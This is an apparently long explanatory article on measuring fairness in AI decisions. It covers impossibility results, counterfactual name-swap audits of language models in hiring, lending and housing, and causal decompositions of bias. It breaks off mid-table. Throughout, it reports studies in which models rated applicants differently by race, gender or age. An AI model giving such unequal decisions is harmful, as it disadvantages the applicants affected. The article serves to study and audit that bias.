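Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined which of seven common fairness measures for yes-or-no decisions can hold together. They counted a combination as possible only if it left the model real freedom across a range of base rates. They found twelve combinations to which no further measure could be added, seven pairs and five triples, so no four of the measures are compatible in this sense.

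For hiring and lending, equal opportunity seems the best of the four measures when the model's decision is final, because the worst mistake is to reject a qualified applicant. Predictive parity matters more when a person uses the model's recommendation to make the decision. If a "yes" is less reliable for one group, the decision-maker has a reason to discount it for everyone in that group.

### The record of who was qualified

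A tester needs only the decisions and each applicant's group to check demographic parity. The other three measures also require a record of who was qualified, and *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models from outside, calls having that record "a strong assumption". A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Guessing can make the measures worthless. If the employer in the example assumed that everyone it rejected was unqualified, the true positive rate would come out at 100% in both groups, as it would for any model at all. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the general error:

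measured TPR = actual TPR × (actual number qualified ÷ recorded number qualified).

Suppose the employer correctly records as qualified all 12 of the qualified people it rejected from A, but only 2 of the 8 it rejected from B. Its records then show 34 qualified applicants in B, and B's measured true positive rate rises from 80% to 94%. A model that selected qualified people from both groups at the same rate would appear to favour B.

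Prejudice in past ratings is harder to detect when error rates are measured against those same ratings. Suppose managers recognised all 60 qualified people in group A but only 30 of the 40 in group B. A model that copied their ratings exactly would have a measured true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, but it would reject ten qualified people from group B.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests the effect of this kind of error by relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative and training models on the altered data. Relabelling even 20% of the group's positive cases could noticeably worsen equal opportunity, and wrong labels did more harm than having too few people from the group in the data.

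Chouldechova raises the same doubt about the COMPAS data, which include only the reoffending that the authorities detected. American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If they catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the measured base rates and error rates are both inaccurate.

Much of what people ask of a language model, such as career advice, has no recorded right answer, so testers cannot compare error rates across groups. They can use only demographic parity, which compares selection rates, or measures that do not compare groups by either rate.

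### Groups within groups

A model can accept women and men at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, and still do badly by Black women. Suppose it screens 640 equally qualified people:

| | Applicants | Accepted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| White men | 400 | 190 | 47.5% |

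The model accepts 70 of 140 women and 250 of 500 men. It also accepts 70 of 140 Black applicants and 250 of 500 white applicants. Each of these rates is 50%, so a tester who checked gender and race separately would find no disparity.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 for the way race and sex can combine to disadvantage Black women. One of her examples was a 1976 case in which Black women sued General Motors over seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they were among the first laid off. The court would not let them combine race and sex in one claim, and it saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before 1964.

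Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Two genders, five racial groups, four age bands and four marital statuses make 160 groups, so a test with 1,000 applicants averages about six people per group. Many researchers do not test age or marital status even on their own. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 67% compared groups by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity, 36% by age and only 3% by marital status.

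In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb tested six models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They used multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. In one question, a Black man and then a white woman approach the narrator, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. In the ambiguous version the right answer is that nobody can tell, while the other version reveals that it was the woman. The test had 5,232 questions combining race with gender and 2,880 combining race with social class, indicated by occupations such as dentist or taxi driver.

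Boufaied and colleagues measured accuracy and how far the models' answers leaned towards stereotypes. They also used two measures of unevenness across combined groups, based on how often each group got the favourable answer:

SF = the largest value, over all groups, of |overall rate − group's rate| × group's share of the sample

DF = the largest value, over all pairs of groups and all answers, of ln(one group's rate ÷ the other's).

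A score of zero on either measure means no difference between groups. Like demographic parity, neither measure depends on which answer was correct, so a perfectly accurate model could score above zero if the correct answers were unevenly distributed across groups.

On the ambiguous questions, five of the models usually declined to guess. They were right on 99% to 100% of the race and gender questions and 82% to 91% of the race and class questions. Llama 3 was right on only 24% and 46%, respectively.

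When the story gave the answer, the models got 67% to 75% of the race and class questions right. Every model was 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype (58% to 67%) than when it fitted the stereotype (72% to 80%). This is the study's clearest evidence of bias, because the models were given the information they needed.

For race and gender, the study reports the reverse, with five of the six models more accurate when the answer contradicted the stereotype. This finding is doubtful because the published accuracy figures for those questions match the stereotype scores to two decimal places for all six models, even though the two measures have different formulas. One set of numbers was probably copied by mistake.

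SF was never above 0.03, but a low SF means little because the formula multiplies each gap by the group's size, so SF can be low even when a small group faces a large disparity. For the 640 applicants above, SF is 0.016, even though the model accepts Black women at half the overall rate. DF for the same applicants is 0.88, the logarithm of 60% ÷ 25%. On the race and class questions with a clear answer, the models' DF ranged from 0.36 to 1.11, and at 1.11 one group's rate is three times another's. On the race and gender questions, DF was infinite for every model except Llama 3, because at least one group never got the favourable answer.

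Boufaied and colleagues also asked each model 448 of the questions 20 times each. Llama 3 gave its most common answer to a question only 73% of the time on average, while the other models did so at least 96% of the time. The sample included 112 ambiguous questions about something bad, such as who stole merchandise. Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer to every one of these at least once, while Claude Sonnet 4 never gave one.

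### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

The measures above require a particular decision, a particular pool of people and usually a record of outcomes. A model that millions of people use for many different tasks has no single decision or pool. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that such a model cannot be fair in general by any of the established definitions, even taken one at a time.

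Anthis and colleagues begin with an early idea of fairness, keeping protected attributes away from the model. When married couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs replied that it did not base decisions on gender. The developer of a language model could hardly say the same, because information about gender, age and race appears throughout the training text. Removing it would also damage the text. In their example, a story says that Alice grew up in Portugal and so finds a trip to South America easy. If the mention of Portugal is deleted, the reader loses the hint that Alice speaks Portuguese, the language of Brazil.

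Their second argument is that there are too many contexts. They cite a proof that no useful model can be fair for every population it might be used on. To illustrate with the hiring example, suppose another town has 100 applicants from each group, with 60 qualified in each. The same model would accept 52 from A and 52 from B, and all four measures would hold, so whether it satisfies demographic parity depends on the town. Contexts also differ by use. Removing gender information for a lender could harm a patient whose doctor needs it.

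Their third argument is that a system built from fair models can still be unfair. Suppose an employer uses two models to screen 100 men and 100 women, and interviews only the applicants whom both accept. Each model accepts 50 men and 50 women. If 40 men but only 20 women pass both screens, twice as many men as women get interviews. The same problem can arise when developers feed one model's output into another, as they now often do.

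Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive these claims mathematically or measure how far a model could partly satisfy the definitions. Their "impossibility" is therefore a weaker claim than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a theorem. Their argument is persuasive when a developer declares its model fair for every purpose, but much less so when a bank wants to know whether the model treats its own loan applicants fairly.

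### Testing one use at a time

The bank can test just that use, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend context-specific evaluations. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) defines a use as a model and the population of prompts it will receive. It chooses fairness measures based on the task and whether the prompts mention protected attributes. In tests of five models on five sets of prompts, results from one set were likely to overstate or understate the risk on another. The accompanying software, described in *LangFair* (2025), calculates the measures from a company's own prompts.

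*Bias in Language Models* (2024) gives stronger evidence against relying on general benchmarks. It used three abstract tests to measure gender and occupation bias in seven models, then measured the same kind of bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises that the models wrote. The model that was least biased on the abstract tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased in the realistic tasks.

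Testing one use at a time largely answers the first of the three arguments. A bank can compare error rates for men and women even if the model can infer gender, because equalized odds does not require the model to lack that information. But the bank needs to know its applicants' genders, and it still cannot show that the model did not use gender.

Testing one use at a time addresses the argument about contexts only where the use is stable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), all the models ranked Asian and female candidates higher when asked to rank candidates for a kidney without considering medical viability. The results also varied with the model, the wording of the prompt and the facts provided, so a hospital that rewrote its prompt would have to test again. A buyer also can't rely on accuracy to find a fair model, because in *LLMs on Trial*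 (2025), which tested models on judicial decisions, the more accurate ones often showed greater bias.

Even when a model's use is stable, the people in the test have to resemble the people the model serves. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that auditing the wrong population can overestimate or underestimate a disparity, and proposes that several auditors pool their queries to cover more of the public. However, an auditor colluding with the model's provider could submit made-up numbers. Open-ended chatbots are even harder to audit because their users keep finding new things to ask.

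The employer with two screening models can answer the argument about fair parts within its own organisation by testing the models together and counting who gets an interview. It cannot test what happens to an applicant who then applies to ten other employers, each with its own combination of models.

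## Changing only the attribute: counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test checks whether a model would have answered differently about the same person if a protected attribute were different. The tester changes only that attribute in the person's file and compares the model's answers. The clerk who resubmitted the divorced woman's loan file as "married" ran such a test. Most of the evidence on discrimination by language models comes from these tests, because they require neither real applicants nor a record of who was qualified.

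### Matched résumés

The method is older than language models. Researchers in Britain were sending employers matched applications by 1970. In the best-known American experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently. Survey data could not settle this, because applicants who look alike in a survey may differ in ways that employers can see.

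Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote the job applications themselves. They used Massachusetts birth records to find first names that were much more common among one race, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not seen that way by the people they asked. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and the researchers randomly assigned a Black name to one résumé in each pair.

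Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate more for white applicants (from 8.5% to 10.8%) than for Black applicants (from 6.2% to 6.7%).

The experiment counted callbacks, so it could not measure gaps in job offers or pay. A name is also an imperfect signal of race. Some employers may not notice the name, many Black Americans do not have a distinctive one, and a name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by looking up the education of mothers who chose each name, and found that it had little relationship with callbacks.

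An employer in such an experiment reads each résumé once, under one name, but a tester can give a language model the same résumé under every name and see how its answer changes. The model has no memory of the earlier versions.

### Anthropic's test of Claude 2.0

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, which their employer, Anthropic, had released that year. Claude 2.0 and its results are long out of date, but the study is a clear example of how to turn a simple word swap into a measurement.

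The researchers had a language model suggest types of decisions and write a short case for each, with blanks for age, gender and race. Every case ended in a yes-or-no question where "yes" favored the person. The researchers read all 96 cases and kept 70, rejecting any that could produce nonsense such as a 90-year-old child. The 70 decisions included mortgages, parole, organ transplants and refunds. In one case, a firm considers hiring an accountant who has glowing references but would need extensive training.

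They then filled in the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American):

9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.

For each prompt, they recorded the probability that Claude gave to "yes" and to "no" as its next word. This reveals shifts too small to change the answer. They divided the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two to get *p*, and converted *p* to log-odds:

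log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Log-odds are useful because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper limit. If Claude already says "yes" to a white man with 95% probability, it can favour someone else by at most five percentage points, however strong its preference.

The last step was a mixed-effects regression, which separates the average effect of each attribute from the peculiarities of each decision:

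y = Xβ + Zu + ε.

Here *y* is the list of log-odds. The term Xβ contains the effects of age, gender and race averaged over all 70 decisions. Zu gives each decision its own starting level and its own demographic effects, since age might matter more in a mortgage than in a refund. ε is whatever remains. The baseline is a white man of 60, and the discrimination score for a group is its coefficient in β. A score of zero means that belonging to the group made no difference on average.

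Suppose the baseline man has an even chance of a "yes", so his odds are 1 and his log-odds are 0. A group with a score of +1.0 has log-odds of 1, and so

odds = e¹ = 2.72

p = 2.72 ÷ (1 + 2.72) = 0.73.

The same discrimination score can mean a rise in the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to only 98%, depending on the baseline man's chance. Readers therefore need to know the starting probability as well as the score to tell how many people would get a different decision. The cases were meant to lean towards "yes", so many of the real differences in probability were probably smaller than the scores suggest.

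Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The pattern was similar across decisions. The score for Black people was almost always positive, and the score for older people was almost always negative or close to zero.

The age result is harder to interpret than the others. The regression fits a straight line through the nine ages, so it would miss a preference for people in the middle of the range. Age is also a legitimate factor in some of the 70 decisions. For example, a model that rejected a 90-year-old for military enlistment would add to the measured discrimination without being unfair.

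A second set of prompts replaced the race and gender labels with names and pronouns. The racial effects and the effect for non-binary people shrank, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Claude may have favoured these groups less only because it did not recognise them from the names. When human raters guessed race and gender from the names, they were right about all the Asian and white names, but only 58% of the Black names and 39% of the non-binary ones.

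Changing the style of the prompts altered the size of the effects but not their direction. Emotional wording made them larger, and a formal list of facts made them smaller.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. One of the most effective said that discrimination was illegal, and another asked Claude to decide as if the protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. These cut the average score to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to 54%. A model that answered "yes" to everyone would also score zero but be useless, so the researchers checked how much the instructions changed Claude's answers overall. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. However, these cases were only one paragraph long. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a later hiring experiment in which simple anti-bias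 prompts failed once the task included realistic context.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from real applications instead of invented paragraphs. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded video interview. They gave a model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked it for a summary and a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

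The study first compared selection rates for the real applicants, using scores from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants when the cut-off was 5, but at lower rates when it was 4. At a cut-off of 3, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the model was biased or the applicants differed in quality.

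The counterfactual test removes that ambiguity. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408 files. They changed the name, title and pronouns throughout, including in the interview. Because some colleges mainly admit women or Black students, they replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random. They also removed mentions of a husband or wife, or of being a mother or father. Then they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, so a small effect could not easily be explained by the models failing to notice the applicant's race or gender.

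The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all now superseded. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones, although the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. GPT-3.5 gave similar results when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The gaps also persisted when they told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines, which is less encouraging than Anthropic's result.

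Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that the gaps come from post-training, when developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not test this.

Other counterfactual tests have found gaps in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5 recommended calling candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The 13 models released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023, and Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured Black people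 in a different test. GPT-3.5 also favoured minority applicants in the Texas experiment. The versions of GPT-3.5 may have differed, but the task probably matters as much as the model's age.

In a mortgage lending experiment by Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang, language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for applicants who were identical except for race, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*.

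### How much else changes with the name

It is hard to change only one attribute. Replacing "Mr." with "Mrs.", for example, changes marital status as well as gender. Keita and colleagues did this in some of their résumés and later found that the choice between "Mrs." and "Ms." affected salary estimates in only one of their five models.

One study made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked models to estimate each applicant's salary. Each model was prompted to act once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. However, the male and female versions differed in more than gender, because the male ones also described the applicant in words such as "decisive" and the female ones in words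 such as "empathetic".

To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and gave both versions of each the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

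The better comparison depends on the question. A court deciding whether a model treats a woman worse because she is a woman needs the comparison with identical descriptions. An employer that wants to know how women will fare may learn more from the full set of differences, if women's applications do use warmer language. Keita and colleagues wrote their descriptions to fit stereotypes, so their résumés can't be used to estimate how often women's applications use such language.

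### Changing a word is not changing a life

Researchers also use "counterfactual" in a more demanding sense. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Write *x* for what the file says about the person, *a* for their actual group and *a′* for another group. Let Ŷₐ be the decision the model makes about them as a member of *a*. The condition is

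P(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | x, a)

for every possible decision *y*. The difficulty lies in Ŷₐ′, the decision about a person who had belonged to the other group from the start, and whose schooling and career might have gone differently.

To estimate a counterfactual outcome, a researcher needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. The researcher first infers unrecorded factors, such as talent or luck, from the person's record. The researcher then changes the person's group and recalculates everything that the group affects, such as grades or pay. Finally, the researcher applies the decision rule to the altered record.

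Suppose a lender approves anyone in a certain job who earns at least $38,000, and in the causal model, women in that job earn $4,000 less than men with the same ability. A woman earning $36,000 applies. If the tester changes "female" to "male" but keeps her income at $36,000, the lender refuses both versions of the application, and the test detects no discrimination. But under the causal model, she would have earned $40,000 as a man and received the loan, so the lender fails counterfactual fairness.

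That failure does not prove the lender should approve her, since she has to repay the loan from the $36,000 she actually earns, and the fault may lie with her employer. Counterfactual fairness is most useful for showing that a decision passes on an earlier disadvantage. Whether the lender has to make up for that disadvantage is a separate moral and legal question.

Some critics doubt that there is a clear answer to who a woman would have been as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, compare sex and race with religion. Being Catholic partly consists in holding certain beliefs and following certain practices, rather than causing them. In their view, sex likewise consists partly of social facts, such as which careers people think suitable for women, so a causal model misdescribes sex if it treats it as an attribute that can be changed on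 its own, with career choice as a separate effect.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that researchers have to say what race is before asking what it causes. They do not think it is enough for an experimenter to change how others perceive a person's race. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related objection from Kohler-Hausmann, that counterfactuals about race reduce it to outward signs such as skin colour.

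One response is to use "backtracking" counterfactuals, as *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does. This means working out which earlier circumstances would have had to be different, instead of changing one fact and keeping its history fixed. The method avoids assuming that race or sex can change separately from everything around it.

These objections apply less to tests that simply swap words. When Gao and colleagues replace one name with another, they don't need a theory of race to report that a model gave a different answer, but they would need one to claim that they had measured the effect of being Black.

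### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Causal models are still useful for working out where a gap comes from. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use the example of an analyst who needs made-up applicants to test an employment service. The analyst asks a language model for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment status and salary. If the stories give men higher salaries than women, sex can be linked to salary in three ways:

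- A direct effect occurs when the model gives a woman a lower salary than a man with the same education and employment.
- An indirect effect passes through something else in the story, as when the model gives women less education and then pays them accordingly.
- A spurious effect comes from a background difference that sex did not cause. If the men in a set of stories are older than the women, and older people earn more, men will have higher salaries for that reason alone.

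The three effects add up to the whole gap. Suppose the stories give women an average salary of $50,000 and men $60,000. A researcher could move from one figure to the other in stages:

| Stories | Average salary | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $50,000 | |
| The same women, paid as men would be with that education and employment | $54,000 | $4,000 (direct) |
| The same women, also given the education and employment they would have had as men | $59,000 | $5,000 (indirect) |
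| Men | $60,000 | $1,000 (spurious) |

The effect measured by swapping a word depends on what the prompt says. If the prompt states the person's education and employment, changing "female" to "male" can reveal only the direct effect on salary. If the model makes up those details, the same swap captures the direct and indirect effects together. In both cases, keeping the age at 40 rules out a spurious effect through age. Most hiring tests supply a complete résumé, so they measure how a model treats men and women with equal records but do not explain why the records of real men and women differ.

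An analyst may want to remove some of these effects and keep others. In the example, the analyst rejects any direct effect of sex on employment or salary but accepts differences that come through education. Okanović and colleagues compare this to the business-necessity defence in discrimination law. Their method adjusts census or survey data to remove the unwanted effects, draws a set of facts from the adjusted data and has the model write a story around them. When they removed all three effects, the remaining gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons across four models. This is not surprising, because the model no longer chooses the facts. The method also depends on good population data and a credible causal diagram, and people must still decide which effects are acceptable.

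Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply a similar analysis to hiring. They generated 60,884 résumés whose mix of gender, race, age, education and experience follows US population data, and had models score them from 0 to 100. They split the indirect effect into a part that passes through education and experience, which an employer may be able to justify, and a part that passes through name and address, which an employer generally cannot.

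In 6 of the 120 cases, the total effect was close to zero although the direct and indirect effects were not. A model might add three points for being a man and subtract three because the men in the pool had less education. Swapping the gender words on matched résumés could reveal this bias, which a comparison of average scores would miss.

Yu and colleagues also report direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no photograph and did not state gender or race. They explain that models can infer these attributes from details such as names. But their analysis already counts names as an indirect route, so direct and indirect effects are not clearly separated in these cases.

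### What a zero result leaves untested

If a counterfactual test finds no gap, the model's average answer did not depend on that signal, in those files and with that prompt. Individual answers may still have depended on it. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 pairs. White names won 953 of these and Black names 443, and the gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

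(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%.

If each side had been favored in 698 pairs, the gap would have been zero, but 1,396 candidates would still have been accepted under one name and rejected under the other. Every model released since 2024, including the four with no significant racial gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. Some of these differences may be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers can estimate the noise by submitting identical files twice. They should report how many answers changed as well as the average gap.

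A test can also find no difference because the decision was never close. In 83% of the job advertisements that Bertrand and Mullainathan answered, the employer called none of the fictitious applicants. This counts as equal treatment but reveals little about how that employer would choose between two applicants it liked. Testing a language model that accepts nearly everyone is just as uninformative unless the tester compares the model's probabilities, as Tamkin and colleagues did, or uses harder cases.

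A model could pass a test that changes only names and pronouns and still mark people down because of other clues to their race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone, which would pass any such test. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the Texas applications, selection rates hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from what was left.

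## How a model learns who the person is, and why the signal matters

Almost any part of the text a language model receives can reveal a person's race or gender. Some files state it explicitly, as in "a 60-year-old Black woman", but most contain only proxies, which are details that let a reader infer it. Models could still infer the race and gender of the Texas teaching applicants from proxies after Gaebler and colleagues had removed names and pronouns.

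Researchers use first names more than any other proxy. Dialect can also reveal race, as can membership in a group such as a society for Black engineers. Some applicants list such memberships on a résumé, while others, as Keita and colleagues note, delete them to avoid discrimination. A college can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had become less biased about stated gender and race but were still biased about educational background. For models that handle images, a photograph shows apparent gender, race and age at once, along with clothes and hairstyle.

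These signals differ in how clearly they identify someone. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions such as whether a user with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a note stating it, a first name such as Tyrone, a question written in African American English, or a record of earlier conversations. They then asked the models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the signal pointed to a Black user.

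| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

The third model, OLMo 2 7B, recognised 65% of the explicit statements and took nearly everyone else to be white.

Proxies are much clearer together. When Keita and colleagues combined a name with affiliations and, for some groups, a language, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time. The models identified only 8% of the white applicants; for the rest, they usually answered that they could not tell.

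### Stated race and gender

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, tested explicit signals in three kinds of decision. Eighteen models from 12 developers rated fictional applicants from 0 to 100 for a $10,000 loan, a final interview for a job as operations manager, and the lease of a one-bedroom flat. One sentence in each prompt described the applicant as young or old, white or Black, a man or a woman, a citizen of a Western or non-Western country, and with or without an undergraduate degree. Five attributes with two values each make 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Everything else about the applicant, such as income or experience, stayed the same within each setting. Each model rated each profile ten times:

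18 models × 32 profiles × 3 settings × 10 ratings = 17,280 ratings.

Chupilkin reports the average marginal effect of each attribute. For gender, the 32 profiles form 16 pairs that differ only in whether the applicant is a woman or a man. Let *x* be one of the 16 combinations of the other four attributes, and μₘ the average of model *m*'s ten ratings of a profile. Then

effect of gender = (1/18) Σₘ (1/16) Σₓ [μₘ(woman, x) − μₘ(man, x)].

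In words, take the difference within each pair, average the 16 differences for each model, and then average the 18 models. The effects, in points out of 100 with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | Loan | Job | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with man | +0.53 (0.26 to 0.81) | +0.37 (0.17 to 0.57) | +0.72 (0.43 to 1.02) |
| Black, compared with white | +0.94 (0.31 to 1.58) | +1.14 (0.67 to 1.61) | +1.62 (1.20 to 2.04) |
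| Degree, compared with none | +1.54 (0.66 to 2.42) | +2.13 (1.41 to 2.85) | +1.22 (0.14 to 2.29) |
| Old, compared with young | −0.41 (−0.71 to −0.10) | −0.38 (−0.59 to −0.17) | −0.09 (−0.41 to 0.24) |

All 18 models rated Black applicants higher for the job and the flat, and 14 did so for the loan. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the exceptions and rated Black applicants lower for the loan.

White men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings, and Black women with degrees the highest. The gap between these two groups was 2.94 points for the loan, 3.66 for the job and 3.56 for the flat. That is almost exactly what the separate effects add up to. For the loan,

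0.53 + 0.94 + 1.54 = 3.01.

Subtracting half of this sum from the average loan rating of 77.29 predicts a rating of 75.8 for white men without degrees. Their actual average was 75.87, so there is little sign that the models reacted to the combination itself. More than half of the gap for both the loan and the job comes from the degree, which is not a protected attribute and may be something an employer has good reason to value.

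The effects are also small. The average job rating was 94.68, and one rating in seven was a perfect 100, so an employer who interviewed everyone rated above 80 would probably have interviewed nearly every candidate.

The experiment used one prompt per setting and repeated it ten times, which shows how much a model's answers vary by chance but not how much the effects depend on the wording. Every prompt gave the applicant's race and gender before the finances, and putting the finances first might have given race and gender less weight. The borrower was also always the same fairly safe prospect, with no late payments in five years and debt payments of $500 a month on an income of $50,000 a year. The confidence intervals cover only differences between models, so they do not reflect this uncertainty.

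### The same signal on a mortgage file

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) found that explicit race labels disadvantaged Black applicants. They drew 1,000 real applications from the 2022 data that American lenders must disclose. Each prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state, with the applicant's race on its own line. The public data lack credit scores, so the researchers tested every application with scores of 640, 715 and 790, using a Black applicant once and a white applicant once at each score. For each of the resulting 6,000 prompts, the model had to approve or refuse the loan and choose an interest rate.

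Their main model was a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical files, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. To show the scale, Bowen and colleagues compared race with credit scores. An increase of 61 points in the score, one standard deviation, raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant needed a score about

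8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 points

higher to have the same chance of approval. The gap widened to 13.3 percentage points for applicants with a credit score one standard deviation below average. On an average loan of $334,000, such a Black borrower would pay about $34,500 more in interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues also gave the applications to other models from 2023 and 2024. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white and 42% of Black applicants. A 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both, and the smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone. But all eight models in the comparison suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The researchers tested gender only on GPT-4 Turbo and found no significant gap.

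The label "Black" lowered an applicant's chances in one study and raised them in another. One possible reason is that newer models have changed, but the date cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude 2.0, released in 2023, favoured people labelled as Black in Anthropic's test. The borrowers also differed. Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps when applicants had heavy debts or wanted to borrow most of the property's value, whereas Chupilkin's borrower had modest debts and wanted a small loan. Mortgages also have a history of discrimination in the United States, which the training text describes at length. Neither study used the other's prompt, so the evidence cannot separate these explanations.

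### What a name conveys

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used names instead of labels. For the version they published in 2025, they wrote about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have replaced. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores and that most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores differed from those of white men with identical qualifications as follows:

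| | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

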